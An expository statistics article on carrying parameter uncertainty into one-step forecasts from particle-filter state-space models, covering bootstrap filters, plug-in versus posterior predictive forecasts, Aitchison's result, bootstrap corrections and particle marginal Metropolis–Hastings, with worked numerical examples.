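# Carrying parameter uncertainty into one-step forecasts from particle-filter state-space models

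## State-space models, particle filters and the one-step forecast

A state-space model treats a series of observations as noisy readings of a hidden quantity, the state, which changes at random from one date to the next. Economists use such models to study inflation and the volatility of share prices, epidemiologists to estimate daily infections, and engineers to track moving targets. A fitted model forecasts the next observation as a probability distribution, which also gives an interval that should contain the outcome, say, 95% of the time. Whether the interval does so depends partly on constants in the model, which the forecaster has had to estimate from limited data. The simplest practice is to treat those estimates as the true values. The alternative is to average the forecast over all the values of the constants that are plausible given the data.

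### The model and two examples

A state-space model consists of a distribution for the starting state and two probability densities. The transition density p(x_t | x_{t−1}, θ) describes how the state x_t at date t depends on the previous state. The observation density p(y_t | x_t, θ) describes how the observation y_t depends on the current state. The static parameters θ, such as noise variances, unlike the state, do not change over time. Writing the densities this way assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state, and that an observation depends only on the state at its own date.

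Stochastic volatility is the standard example from finance. The observation y_t is the return on a share or an index on day t, and the state x_t is the logarithm of that day's variance:

y_t = exp(x_t / 2) ε_t

x_t = μ + φ(x_{t−1} − μ) + σ η_t

Here ε_t and η_t are independent standard normal shocks. Given the state, the return is normal with mean zero and variance exp(x_t), so calm and turbulent periods come from slow movements in x_t. The parameters θ = (μ, φ, σ) are the long-run level of log-variance, its persistence, and the size of its daily shocks. *Particle filtering within adaptive Metropolis Hastings sampling* (2009) adds occasional outliers and correlation between the two shocks. Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, use a simpler version in which log-variance follows a random walk, which leaves only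 the shock variance to estimate.

The second example is the daily number of new infections in an epidemic. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, model New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave with two hidden quantities. One is the reproduction number R_t, the average number of people each case infects, whose logarithm follows a random walk with standard deviation σ_R. The other is the number of local infections I_t, which has a Poisson distribution whose mean is R_t times a weighted sum of recent infections, including those of travellers arriving from abroad. Health authorities see only reported cases, which the model treats as a count with mean I_t and variance I_t + κI_t², so κ measures how erratic the reporting is. The static parameters are σ_R and κ.

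This second model violates the first assumption because today's infections depend on those of many earlier days. The assumption holds again if the state is enlarged to include R_t and all the recent infection counts that still affect new infections. Steyn and colleagues get a similar effect by storing each simulated history's own recent past with it.

### One cycle of the bootstrap filter

The filtered distribution p(x_t | y_{1:t}, θ) describes the state at date t given all the observations up to that date, y_{1:t}. The smoothed distribution p(x_t | y_{1:T}, θ) also uses later data, up to some date T, and is generally narrower. It is useful for reconstructing the past, such as the course of an epidemic. A forecaster has no later data, and *Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation* (2026) repeats the point that a one-step forecast needs only the filtered distribution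 of the last state. The earlier states don't need to be smoothed, which saves a good deal of work.

Filtering alternates between two equations. The first moves the state forward before the new observation arrives, and the second corrects the result by Bayes' theorem once it has:

p(x_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ) = ∫ p(x_t | x_{t−1}, θ) p(x_{t−1} | y_{1:t−1}, θ) dx_{t−1}

p(x_t | y_{1:t}, θ) = p(y_t | x_t, θ) p(x_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ) / p(y_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ)

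If the model is linear with normal noise, the Kalman filter solves both exactly. For stochastic volatility and infection counts, the integral has no closed form. *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) proposed representing the distribution of the state by a set of random samples, now known as particles. Its algorithm, the bootstrap filter, is still the simplest particle filter. With N_x particles representing the filtered distribution at date t−1, one cycle goes as follows.

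1. Propagate. For each particle, draw a new state from the transition density. The new particles are possible values of x_t before anyone has seen y_t.
2. Weight. Give particle i the weight w_t^i = p(y_t | x_t^i, θ), the density of the actual observation if that particle were the true state.
3. Resample. Draw N_x particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Poor particles mostly vanish, good ones multiply, and the copies separate again at the next propagation because each receives its own shock.

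Three particles are far too few for real work but enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that propagation in the stochastic volatility model has put them at log-variances of −1, 0 and 1, and that the day's return is then 2. The three variances are 0.37, 1 and 2.72, and the normal density at 2 gives weights of 0.003, 0.054 and 0.116, or about 2%, 31% and 67% of the total. The most likely result of resampling is two copies of the highest-variance particle, one of the middle particle and none of the lowest-variance particle. This is sensible because a return of 2 is strong evidence against a low variance that day.

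The bootstrap filter only requires a way to simulate the next state and a formula for the observation density, so it can be used with any epidemic model that can be simulated, however complicated. Its weakness is that it ignores y_t when propagating particles. When observations are very precise, most particles land far from the states that fit y_t and get almost no weight. Other filters use y_t to guide the particles, but the choice of filter may not matter much for forecasting. In *Forecasting observables with particle filters*, Leung, Forbes and colleagues (2019) compared the bootstrap filter with four more elaborate ones on simulated returns and on daily returns of the S&P 500 index, holding the number of particles fixed. The filters differed in efficiency, but their one-step forecasts were almost equally accurate, even when the model was wrong.

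### The likelihood as a by-product

The weights have a second use. The denominator in Bayes' theorem above, p(y_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ), is the density that the model gave to y_t one step ahead:

p(y_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ) = ∫ p(y_t | x_t, θ) p(x_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ) dx_t

This is an average of the observation density over the predicted state. The propagated particles are (approximately) draws of that predicted state, and the weights are the observation density at each of them. So the plain average of the weights, before normalisation, estimates the integral:

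p(y_t | y_{1:t−1}, θ) ≈ (1/N_x) Σ_i w_t^i

In the three-particle example, the average weight is 0.058. By the chain rule of probability, the likelihood of the whole series, p(y_{1:t} | θ), is the product of these one-step densities over all dates, so the product of the average weights estimates it. In practice, one adds up the logarithms of the average weights.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for System Identification*, by Schön, Lindsten and colleagues, reviews theoretical results on the quality of this estimate. The product is unbiased for any number of particles, so its mean over repeated runs of the filter is the true likelihood, although its logarithm is too low on average. The product's relative variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series, so a series twice as long needs about twice as many particles for the same precision. The error in the filtered distribution,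 however, stays bounded however long the filter runs if the influence of the distant past fades quickly enough, even though each approximation builds on the previous one.

All of these statements are about Monte Carlo error, the part of a computed answer's error that comes from using a finite number of random draws. *Getting Started with Particle Metropolis-Hastings for Inference in Nonlinear Dynamical Models* (Dahlin and Schön, 2015) gives the usual rate at which this error shrinks. The variance of a particle estimate of the state falls as 1/N_x, where N_x is the number of particles, so halving the typical error takes four times as many particles.

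### From particles to a forecast when θ is known

Let t now be the forecast origin, the date whose data are the last that the forecast may use. With θ known, the forecast density of the next observation is

p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ) = ∫∫ p(y_{t+1} | x_{t+1}, θ) p(x_{t+1} | x_t, θ) p(x_t | y_{1:t}, θ) dx_{t+1} dx_t

The filter already performs nearly all the steps needed for a one-step forecast. We resample the particles at date t and propagate them once more, but we don't weight them because y_{t+1} has not been observed yet. There are two ways to turn the propagated particles x_{t+1}^i into a forecast of y_{t+1}.

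The first gives a density. The forecast density at any possible value y is the average of the observation density over the particles, (1/N_x) Σ_i p(y | x_{t+1}^i, θ), and repeating the calculation over a grid of values traces out the whole density. The formula is the same as for the average weight, but with a hypothetical y instead of the observed one. In the example above, the forecast density at 2 was 0.058 before the day began, and this became the day's factor in the likelihood once the return was observed.

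The second route simulates observations by drawing one y from the observation density for each particle. Sorting the draws and cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% interval. This route suits counts such as reported cases, and it works even when the forecaster mainly wants some function of the outcome. The density route gives a smoother result for the same number of particles because it skips one layer of random drawing. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) uses propagated particles to compute what the next disease survey would probably find at each sample size under consideration.

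The forecast is a mixture, and its shape can differ a lot from that of any one component. The three particles at −1, 0 and 1 have an average variance of 1.36, and a normal distribution with that variance puts a probability of about 0.06% on a return larger than 4 in either direction. The mixture of the three normals has the same variance but puts about 0.5% there, eight times as much, almost all of it from the particle at 1. A forecaster who replaced the particles with a single average variance would therefore greatly underestimate the probability of extreme returns, even though the forecast's variance would be correct.

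### The plug-in forecast and the integrated forecast

Outside textbooks θ is not known. The prior p(θ) expresses what the forecaster believes about the parameters before seeing the data. The posterior p(θ | y_{1:t}) is the distribution of the parameters after the data, proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The forecaster can boil the posterior (or the likelihood alone) down to one point estimate θ̂, such as its mean or its maximum, or can keep all of it. The two choices lead to two forecasts:

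Plug-in: p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ̂)

Integrated: p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}) = ∫ p(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ) p(θ | y_{1:t}) dθ

The plug-in forecast is the known-θ forecast with the estimate θ̂ treated as the true value. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) describes the integrated forecast, also known as the posterior predictive distribution, as the posterior expectation of the forecast that takes θ as given. The integrated forecast depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on any particular value of θ.

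To compute it, Leung and colleagues take many draws of θ from the posterior, using one of the methods in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein, 2010). They compute the one-step density for each draw on a common grid of outcomes and average the densities point by point. Each density needs its own filtered state, because θ enters the integral through the filtered distribution p(x_t | y_{1:t}, θ) as well as through the observation and transition densities. In the stochastic volatility model, a large σ lets log-variance move fast, so a filter run with a large σ attributes more of yesterday's big return to a jump in volatility, and less to chance, than one run with a small σ. Running one filter at θ̂ and varying θ only in the last step would miss this difference and produce neither of the two forecasts above.

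### Four sources of forecast error

A forecast from a state-space model can be wrong for four reasons, and the two forecasts account for different numbers of them.

Observation noise would remain even if the forecaster knew the next state exactly. For example, a share's return is unpredictable even when its variance is known, and the number of reported cases is uncertain even when the number of infections is known.

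Uncertainty about the state has two sources. The data do not determine x_t exactly at the forecast origin, and a new shock then moves the state to x_{t+1}. The spread of the propagated particles represents both. This spread produced the heavy tails in the three-particle example.

The two forecasts differ in how they treat uncertainty about θ. In the New Zealand epidemic, Steyn and colleagues estimated the reporting parameter κ at 0.018, with a 95% posterior interval from 0.0007 to 0.067. On a day with 100 infections, the point estimate implies a standard deviation of about 17 reported cases, and the ends of the interval imply about 10 and 28. A plug-in forecast uses only the point estimate, while an integrated forecast mixes over the whole range of κ.

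The fourth source is a wrong model, and the same New Zealand data show how large its effect can be. A simpler model, which did not separate imported cases from local ones and treated reports as infections, put the peak reproduction number at 6.8 (95% interval 4.9 to 10.3). The model described earlier put it at 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4). The intervals are far apart even though both calculations averaged over their static parameters. The posterior covers only the values of θ inside the assumed model, so averaging over it cannot reveal a missing feature such as infected travellers. Martin and colleagues point out that conventional Bayesian forecasting generally assumes that the model matches the process behind the data.

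The plug-in forecast therefore allows for the first two sources, and the integrated forecast for the first three. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, divides the sources differently. It separates shocks from a mismeasured starting state, and a wrong specification from an economy that changes during the forecast period. The last two are hard to tell apart in a one-step forecast, and both count here as a wrong model. Monte Carlo error is not on the list because more computing power can reduce it, by allowing more particles and parameter draws, but cannot reduce any of the four sources.

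Ordinary forecasting practice often leaves out both of the last two sources. The most common way to compute a prediction interval, according to *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), is to apply theoretical formulae conditional on a best-fitting model. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that for exponential smoothing models, a common family of forecasting methods, intervals with a stated level of 95% contained only 71% to 87% of the outcomes in held-out test data. That shortfall is large, but it combines the effects of parameter error, a wrong choice of model and changes in the series after the forecast origin, so it does not show how much averaging over θ alone would have recovered.

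## What averaging over the parameters changes in the forecast

The integrated forecast is a mixture of known-θ forecasts, so its variance follows from the law of total variance, an identity that holds for any mixture:

Var(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}) = E_θ[ Var(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ) ] + Var_θ( E[y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ] )

E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance over the posterior distribution of θ. The first term is the average forecast variance, which is what would remain, on average, if θ were known. The second term measures how much the forecast mean varies with θ.

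A plug-in forecast has variance Var(y_{t+1} | y_{1:t}, θ̂), which leaves out the spread of means across values of θ and uses the variance at θ̂ in place of the average variance. Santos and Franco (2017) warn that plugging in understates the prediction error and makes intervals too narrow. This is generally true, but the plug-in interval can be the wider one for a particular series if θ̂ puts the noise variance well above its posterior mean.

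### Three routes from θ to the forecast

The random walk plus noise model is simple enough to show how θ acts through the filtered state, the transition and the observation noise. In this model, y_t = x_t + ε_t and x_t = x_{t−1} + η_t, where the shocks ε_t and η_t are normal with variances 1 and q. After a long run of data, the Kalman filter predicts the next state with error variance P = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2, and each new observation moves the estimated state by a fraction K = P/(1 + P) of the forecast error. K is 0.27 when q = 0.1 and 0.62 when q = 1.

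Suppose the posterior puts half its weight on each of these two values, both filters expected an observation of 0, and the observation was 2. The next forecast then has mean 0.54 and variance 1.37 if q = 0.1, and mean 1.24 and variance 2.62 if q = 1. The average variance is 1.99 and the variance of the two means is 0.12, so the difference between the means adds little to the total variance. After an observation of 4, the variance of the means would be 0.48, or about a fifth of the total, and after an observation of 0 it would be zero. This part of parameter uncertainty is therefore largest just after a surprise, because different values of q imply that different amounts of the surprise will last.

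In this example, q affects the forecast through the filtered state (by way of K) and through the transition (as the variance of the next shock). If the variance of ε_t were also unknown, it would add a third route, through the observation density. *A Case-Study of Sample-Based Bayesian Forecasting Algorithms* (Brown, 2022) uses a stochastic volatility model that lacks this third route, because θ does not appear in its observation density. The expected return in that model is also zero for every θ, so the spread of means is zero. Averaging over θ still changes the forecast, but only through the average variance and the shape of the distribution.

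### Independent normal data, worked exactly

The simplest case is independent normal observations, where there is no moving state and everything has an exact formula. Let y_1, …, y_n have mean μ and variance σ². Let ȳ be the sample mean and s² the sample variance with divisor n − 1.

Take σ² as known at first, with a flat prior for μ. The posterior of μ is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. The average variance is then σ² and the spread of means is σ²/n, so the integrated forecast is normal with variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The plug-in 95% interval is ȳ ± 1.96σ. The error y_{n+1} − ȳ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n) in repeated samples as well, so the plug-in interval contains the next observation with probability

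P( |Z| < 1.96 / √(1 + 1/n) )

where Z is standard normal. With n = 10 the limit is 1.869 and the coverage is 93.8%.

If the variance is also unknown, the usual vague prior is proportional to 1/σ². Under the posterior, (n − 1)s²/σ² then has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Given σ², the forecast is still normal with variance σ²(1 + 1/n), and therefore

(y_{n+1} − ȳ) / ( s√(1 + 1/n) ) = Z · σ/s = Z / √( χ²_{n−1} / (n − 1) )

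The right-hand side is by definition a Student's t variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so the exact predictive distribution is a t distribution centred on ȳ. The ratio on the left has this same distribution in repeated samples, whatever the true μ and σ, so the integrated 95% interval covers exactly 95% of outcomes. The plug-in interval ȳ ± 1.96s has coverage P(|t_9| < 1.869), just over 90.5%, when n = 10, and P(|t_99| < 1.950), or 94.6%, when n = 100. Maximum likelihood divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance, which lowers the coverage at n = 10 to 89.0%.

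With n = 10, the integrated forecast has a variance of 1.41s², against s² for the plug-in forecast. The spread of means contributes only 0.13s². The average variance is 1.29s², because the posterior of σ² has a long right tail that pulls its mean above s². So most of the variance missing from the plug-in forecast comes from fixing σ², and less from fixing μ.

### Why the tails change more than the middle

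The integrated interval is wider at every level, but by very different amounts. The table gives half-widths for n = 10, in units of s.

| Level | Plug-in | Integrated | Wider by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 9% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 2.37 | 21% |
| 99% | 2.58 | 3.41 | 32% |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 5.01 | 52% |

Uncertainty about μ alone would widen every interval by 4.9%. The rest of the widening comes from uncertainty about σ² and grows with the interval's coverage level. Ignoring parameter uncertainty has the worst consequences for rare events. Outcomes fall outside the plug-in 99.9% interval 1.2% of the time, twelve times the nominal 0.1%.

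As in the three-particle forecast, the cause is that the probability of an extreme outcome rises much faster than in proportion to the standard deviation. For example, if a normal distribution centred on zero has a standard deviation of either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability, the chance of an outcome beyond ±3 is 0.02% in the first case and 1.24% in the second. The average, 0.63%, is more than twice the 0.27% that a standard deviation of 1 would give. Near the centre the two cases almost cancel, so the interval from −0.67 to 0.67 contains 51.3% of this mixture, compared with 50% of a standard normal distribution.

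More generally, suppose the forecast is a mixture of normal distributions with the same mean and an uncertain variance V. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3(1 + Var(V)/E(V)²). A single normal distribution has kurtosis 3, so any uncertainty about V raises the kurtosis above 3. In a stochastic volatility model, uncertainty about the state already makes V uncertain, and uncertainty about θ generally makes the tails heavier still.

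### Aitchison's result

A forecaster could widen plug-in intervals by any factor, and wider intervals are not necessarily better. The main theoretical argument for averaging over the posterior, rather than simply widening the intervals, is a 1975 result by Aitchison. It uses the log score, the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so higher is better. If θ is drawn from the prior, and the data D and the next outcome y are then drawn from the model with that θ, no forecasting rule has a higher expected log score than the integrated forecast p(y | D).

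The proof is short. Let r(y | D) be the forecast density from any other rule. Averaging over θ first turns the joint distribution of D and y into p(D) p(y | D), so the expected score of r is

∫ p(D) ∫ p(y | D) log r(y | D) dy dD

For any given D, the integrated forecast beats r by

∫ p(y | D) log[ p(y | D) / r(y | D) ] dy

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from p. Since log z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, the divergence is at least ∫ p(y | D) (1 − r(y | D)/p(y | D)) dy, which is 1 − 1 = 0. It equals zero only if the two densities agree, so any other rule, including the plug-in rule, does worse unless it gives the same density as p.

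The result depends on the model being right, the posterior being exact, and the prior describing the values of θ that the forecaster will meet. It also concerns an average over the prior. For a particular true θ, another rule can do better, and the plug-in forecast certainly does if θ̂ equals the truth. In the normal example, this qualification makes no difference because the t distribution's expected advantage over the plug-in forecast is the same for every μ and σ. The statistician Kuboki, citing Aitchison, notes that the plug-in forecast often scores worse at every value of θ than an integrated forecast with a vague prior.

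No such general guarantee holds for state-space models. If the prior is concentrated on the wrong noise variances and there is only a short series to correct it, the integrated forecast can easily be worse than a maximum-likelihood plug-in forecast, although short series are also where averaging can help most.

### The case for plugging in

Parameter uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and the other sources of forecast error mostly don't. In a regular model, meaning roughly one whose likelihood is smooth and whose true parameters are not at the edge of their range, the posterior variance of θ is about C/n for some constant C. Write m(θ) and v(θ) for the forecast mean and variance at θ. For a single parameter, a Taylor expansion around θ̂ gives

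Var_θ(m(θ)) ≈ m′(θ̂)² C/n

E_θ[v(θ)] − v(θ̂) ≈ v′(θ̂)(E[θ] − θ̂) + ½ v″(θ̂) C/n

The posterior mean and the usual point estimates also differ by an amount of order 1/n, so the whole difference between the integrated and plug-in variances is of order 1/n. The gap in coverage shrinks at the same rate. In the normal example, it falls from about 4.5 percentage points at n = 10 to 0.4 at n = 100.

The gain in log score shrinks even faster. For given data, the expected gain is the divergence between the two forecasts, which is roughly half the mean squared proportional difference between their densities. If the densities differ by a proportion of order 1/n, the gain is of order 1/n². In the normal example with both parameters unknown, it is 0.046 per observation at n = 10 and 0.0003 at n = 100. A gain of 0.0003 would be almost impossible to detect in real forecasts, even though the integrated forecast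 is still better.

In simulations of state-space models, the shortfall in reported error variance shrinks at close to the 1/n rate, where n is the number of observations. Rodríguez and Ruiz, in *Bootstrap prediction mean squared errors of unobserved states*, simulated the random walk plus noise model with q = 0.25 and ran the Kalman filter with estimated parameters. The filter's reported error variance for the next state was too low by an average of 13.6% with 40 observations, 6.5% with 100 and 1.0% with 500. In a similar experiment, Pfeffermann and Tiller (2004), in *Bootstrap Approximation to Prediction MSE for State-Space Models with Estimated Parameters*, found shortfalls of 18.5% with 40 observations and 7.6% with 100.

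These percentages are for the hidden state, and the shortfall is smaller for the next observation. With q = 0.25, the state accounts for only about 40% of the variance of a one-step forecast, and observation noise accounts for the rest. A shortfall of 13.6% in the state's variance therefore reduces the forecast variance by 5% to 6%, which would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 94.3%. Errors in the estimated noise variance would add to this. For a one-step forecast from a well-behaved model with a few hundred observations, the shortfall is therefore a weak objection to the plug-in forecast. Brown also accepts that ignoring parameter uncertainty may be reasonable in practice with enough data.

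### When the 1/n argument fails

The amount of data needed depends on the parameter. The n in the argument counts only the observations that carry information about that parameter, and this count can be far smaller than the length of the series.

Noise variances in the state equation are often poorly estimated, because the state is observed only through noise. Pfeffermann and Tiller simulated many series of 84 observations from a model with a trend whose slope drifts slowly. The true variance of the slope's shocks was 0.0024, with a logarithm of −6.0. The estimated logarithms had a median of −6.4 but a mean of −9.7, because in many series the maximum-likelihood estimate was almost zero. The distribution of the estimates was much the same with 240 observations, so even twenty years of monthly data were not enough for standard large-sample theory to apply.

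In the random walk plus noise model, if q̂ = 0, the state never moves and the plug-in forecast is the plain average of all past observations, however old. The posterior would normally keep much of its probability on positive values of q, so the integrated forecast would still give more weight to recent observations.

Parameter uncertainty can also matter in long macroeconomic series. Rodríguez and Ruiz fitted a model of US output, inflation, unemployment and investment to 221 quarters of data, from 1948 to 2003. One of its hidden states is the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The gap's average error variance was 0.0143 using the Kalman filter with estimated parameters, and 0.0283 using a bootstrap that allowed for parameter uncertainty. Other corrections gave values from 0.0104 to 0.0238, and because the output gap is never observed,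 we can't check which is right. But one would expect a smaller difference between the Kalman filter and bootstrap values if the 1/n effect of parameter uncertainty had mostly disappeared.

Parameters that matter only in rare regimes are another exception. Suppose 10 of 1,000 days of returns are crisis days, each kind of day has its own normal distribution, and the forecaster knows which kind tomorrow will be. On an ordinary day, the plug-in 95% interval covers almost exactly 95%. On a crisis day, the calculation above with n = 10 gives coverage of about 90.5%. Overall coverage is still 94.9% because crisis days are only 1% of the total, so the usual checks can miss the problem if they look only at the overall figure.

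### Corrections without a full posterior

Statisticians working with linear state-space models have long had ways to allow for estimated parameters without computing a full posterior distribution. Pfeffermann and Tiller describe the main ones. Ansley and Kohn (1986) started from the plug-in error variance of the state, P(θ̂), and added a term for the estimation error:

P(θ̂) + g′ I(θ̂)⁻¹ g

The vector g contains the derivatives of the estimated state with respect to each parameter, and g′ is its transpose. I(θ̂) is the information matrix, whose inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the errors in θ̂. The added term is the spread of means from the variance decomposition, assuming the estimated state is linear in θ. The average variance stays at its plug-in value.

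Hamilton (1986) instead drew many values of θ from a normal distribution centred on θ̂, ran the Kalman filter at each one, averaged the variances and added the variance of the estimated states. This is the full decomposition with a normal approximation in place of the posterior. Pfeffermann and Tiller proposed a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial series from the fitted model and re-estimates θ on each. The differences between the artificial and original estimates then serve as a sample of estimation errors. Their simulation of the random walk plus noise model gave these average errors in the state's variance:

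| Method | 40 observations | 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in | −18.5% | −7.6% |
| Hamilton | −9.5% | −4.3% |
| Ansley and Kohn | −7.5% | −3.2% |
| Parametric bootstrap | +0.6% | +1.6% |

The two 1986 methods remove only about half of the shortfall or a little more. One reason is that the normal approximation fits badly when estimates cluster near zero. Another is that the plug-in variance P(θ̂) has a bias of order 1/n, as large as the term the correction adds. Quenneville and Singh (2000), in *Bayesian Prediction Mean Squared Error for State Space Models with Estimated Parameters*, extended both methods to address this bias. In Pfeffermann and Tiller's simulation, the extended versions helped with 100 observations but not with 40.

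The bootstrap's advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because although it was right on average, it was no more accurate for a single series. With 40 observations, its typical error for one series (the root mean squared error) was 34.1% of the true variance, against 33.7% for the plug-in value. Rodríguez and Ruiz also got a much worse result from the same bootstrap, a shortfall of 7.7% with 40 observations. They reduced this to 1.9% by running the filter on the original data with each re-estimated θ, so that the result depended on the observed series.

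Those methods correct the variance of the state. *Bootstrap prediction intervals in state–space models* (Rodriguez and Ruiz, 2009) proposes a four-step bootstrap that directly produces intervals for the next observation.

1. Estimate θ, run the Kalman filter and collect the one-step forecast errors, each divided by its estimated standard deviation.
2. Draw from these errors with replacement, build an artificial series from them, and re-estimate the parameters on it to get θ*.
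3. Run the filter with θ*, so that the estimate of the last state changes with the parameters, and simulate the next observation by adding another resampled error.
4. Repeat many times and take percentiles of the simulated observations as the interval.

Rodriguez (2010), in *Bootstrapping Unobserved Component Models*, tested these intervals on 1,000 simulated series for each setting. With 50 observations and normal noise, the effect on one-step forecasts was small and mixed. Coverage of the 95% interval rose from 92.7% to 93.6% with q = 0.1 but fell from 93.6% to 92.8% with q = 1, although the intervals were slightly wider on average. This is probably because 50 resampled errors give a noisy estimate of the tails. At fifteen steps ahead, coverage improved more clearly, from 91.5% to 94.0% with q = 0.1. Rodriguez concludes that parameter uncertainty matters most when the series is short, the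 signal is weak relative to the noise and the horizon is long, so the one-step forecast is the least favourable case for any correction.

The bootstrap improved one-step forecasts more when the observation noise was skewed. With q = 0.1 and 50 observations, 1.0% of outcomes fell below the standard interval and 4.9% fell above it, though its overall coverage of 94.1% looked fine. For the bootstrap interval, 2.7% fell below and 3.1% above. This improvement came from dropping the assumption of normal errors and had little to do with parameter uncertainty.

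Pfeffermann and Tiller thought that their bootstrap could also work for nonlinear models, with suitable changes. But every artificial series needs its own estimate of θ, and without a Kalman filter to compute the likelihood, each estimate would take many runs of a particle filter.

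## From posterior draws to a forecast at one date

The integrated forecast requires draws from the posterior of θ and, for each draw, a particle filter run at that value of θ. Particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings (PMMH), which Andrieu and colleagues introduced, supplies the draws. Apart from a prior, it requires only what a known-θ forecast already uses.

### Drawing parameters with PMMH

Metropolis–Hastings can sample from a distribution even if we can compute its density only up to a constant. It proposes moves between parameter values and accepts or rejects each one according to a ratio of densities. In the long run, the fraction of iterations it spends in each region matches that region's posterior probability. The ordinary method needs the exact likelihood, which is unavailable for most nonlinear state-space models, so PMMH uses the particle filter's estimate, the product of the average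 weights at each time step. Let p̂(θ) be this estimate, computed from the data up to the forecast origin. One iteration from a current value θ goes as follows.

1. Propose. Draw a candidate θ* from a proposal density q(θ* | θ), usually a normal distribution centred on θ.
2. Filter. Run a particle filter at θ* through the whole series to get p̂(θ*).
3. Compare. Compute the ratio a = p̂(θ*) p(θ*) q(θ | θ*) / [ p̂(θ) p(θ) q(θ* | θ) ], where p(θ) is the prior density.
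4. Accept or reject. With probability min(1, a), move to θ* and store p̂(θ*) with it. Otherwise stay at θ and keep its old estimate p̂(θ).

With a normal proposal centred on the current value, the two q terms are equal and cancel. After many iterations, the forecaster discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting point, and treats the rest as draws from the posterior. A θ that remains the current value for five iterations counts as five draws. Neighbouring draws are correlated, and the usual measure of how much information they carry is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would give the same precision.

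An older sampler alternates between updating the parameters and updating the states one at a time. Andrieu and colleagues compared it with PMMH on 500 simulated observations from a model in which the data depend on the square of the state, so the state's sign is uncertain. With about the same amount of computing, the older sampler got stuck on a minor peak of the posterior in most runs and overestimated the size of the state's shocks. PMMH never got stuck from the same starting values. Forecasts based on the stuck draws would probably have been too wide, and careful averaging afterwards would not have fixed that.

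### Why a noisy likelihood gives the exact posterior

One would expect noise in p̂ to blur the posterior, but it doesn't, because p̂ is unbiased. Doucet, Pitt and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient implementation of Markov chain Monte Carlo when using an unbiased likelihood estimator*, give a short version of the argument. Let u stand for all the random numbers that the filter uses, with density m(u), so that the estimate is a fixed function p̂(θ, u). Now define a joint density for θ and u:

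π(θ, u) = p(θ | y_{1:t}) m(u) p̂(θ, u) / p(y_{1:t} | θ)

Unbiasedness means that ∫ m(u) p̂(θ, u) du = p(y_{1:t} | θ). Integrating u out of π therefore leaves the exact posterior, p(θ | y_{1:t}).

PMMH is ordinary Metropolis–Hastings applied to this joint density, with θ* drawn from q and fresh random numbers u* drawn from m. The m terms cancel in the acceptance ratio. The exact likelihood cancels too, because p(θ | y_{1:t}) is proportional to p(y_{1:t} | θ) p(θ). This leaves the ratio a in step 3, which contains only quantities we can compute. Andrieu and colleagues call such algorithms "exact approximations" because they have the right long-run distribution for any number of particles, even one.

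A toy case shows how the noise in the likelihood estimates averages out. Suppose θ can only be A or B, with equal priors and a true likelihood of 1 for both, so each has posterior probability 50%. The filter always returns 1 at A, but at B it returns 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Each iteration proposes a switch. From A, the chain moves to B with a low estimate with probability ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, and with a high estimate with probability ½ × 1 = 0.5. It returns to A at the next iteration with probability 1 if the estimate at B was low, and 2/3 if it was high. In the long run, the chain spends 50% of its time at A, 12.5% at B with a low estimate and 37.5% at B with a high one. The total for B matches its posterior probability of 50% because the longer stays after high estimates exactly offset the shorter stays after low ones.

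This only works if the chain keeps the old estimate after a rejection. Rerunning the filter at the current θ on every iteration would prevent one unusually high estimate from keeping the chain stuck, but it makes the method inexact and doubles the number of filter runs. In the toy case, the chain with reruns leaves B with probability 0.83 and enters it with probability 0.75, so it spends only 47.4% of its time there.

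### How noisy the estimate should be

The chain eventually samples from the right posterior with any number of particles, but with too few it converges very slowly. If the filter happens to overestimate the likelihood at the current θ by a factor of 20, an equally good candidate with an accurate estimate has only a 5% chance of acceptance, and the chain may repeat the same value for dozens of iterations. Using more particles makes large overestimates less likely but slows every iteration.

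The usual way to measure the noise is the standard deviation s of the log-likelihood estimate over repeated runs of the filter at one θ. For a long series, the error in the log-likelihood is roughly normal with mean −s²/2 and variance s², the combination that makes the likelihood itself unbiased. Lucky estimates last longer, so the errors of the values that the chain holds centre on +s²/2 instead. A new candidate therefore starts with an average handicap of s². Even if every candidate came straight from the posterior, the average acceptance rate would be only

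2Φ(−s / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 67% for s = 0.6, 40% for s = 1.2, 23% for s = 1.7 and 3% for s = 3. Going from 1.2 to 0.6 takes four times as many particles, because the variance falls as 1/N_x, and raises acceptance by a factor of less than two. That is why the best value of s is not close to zero.

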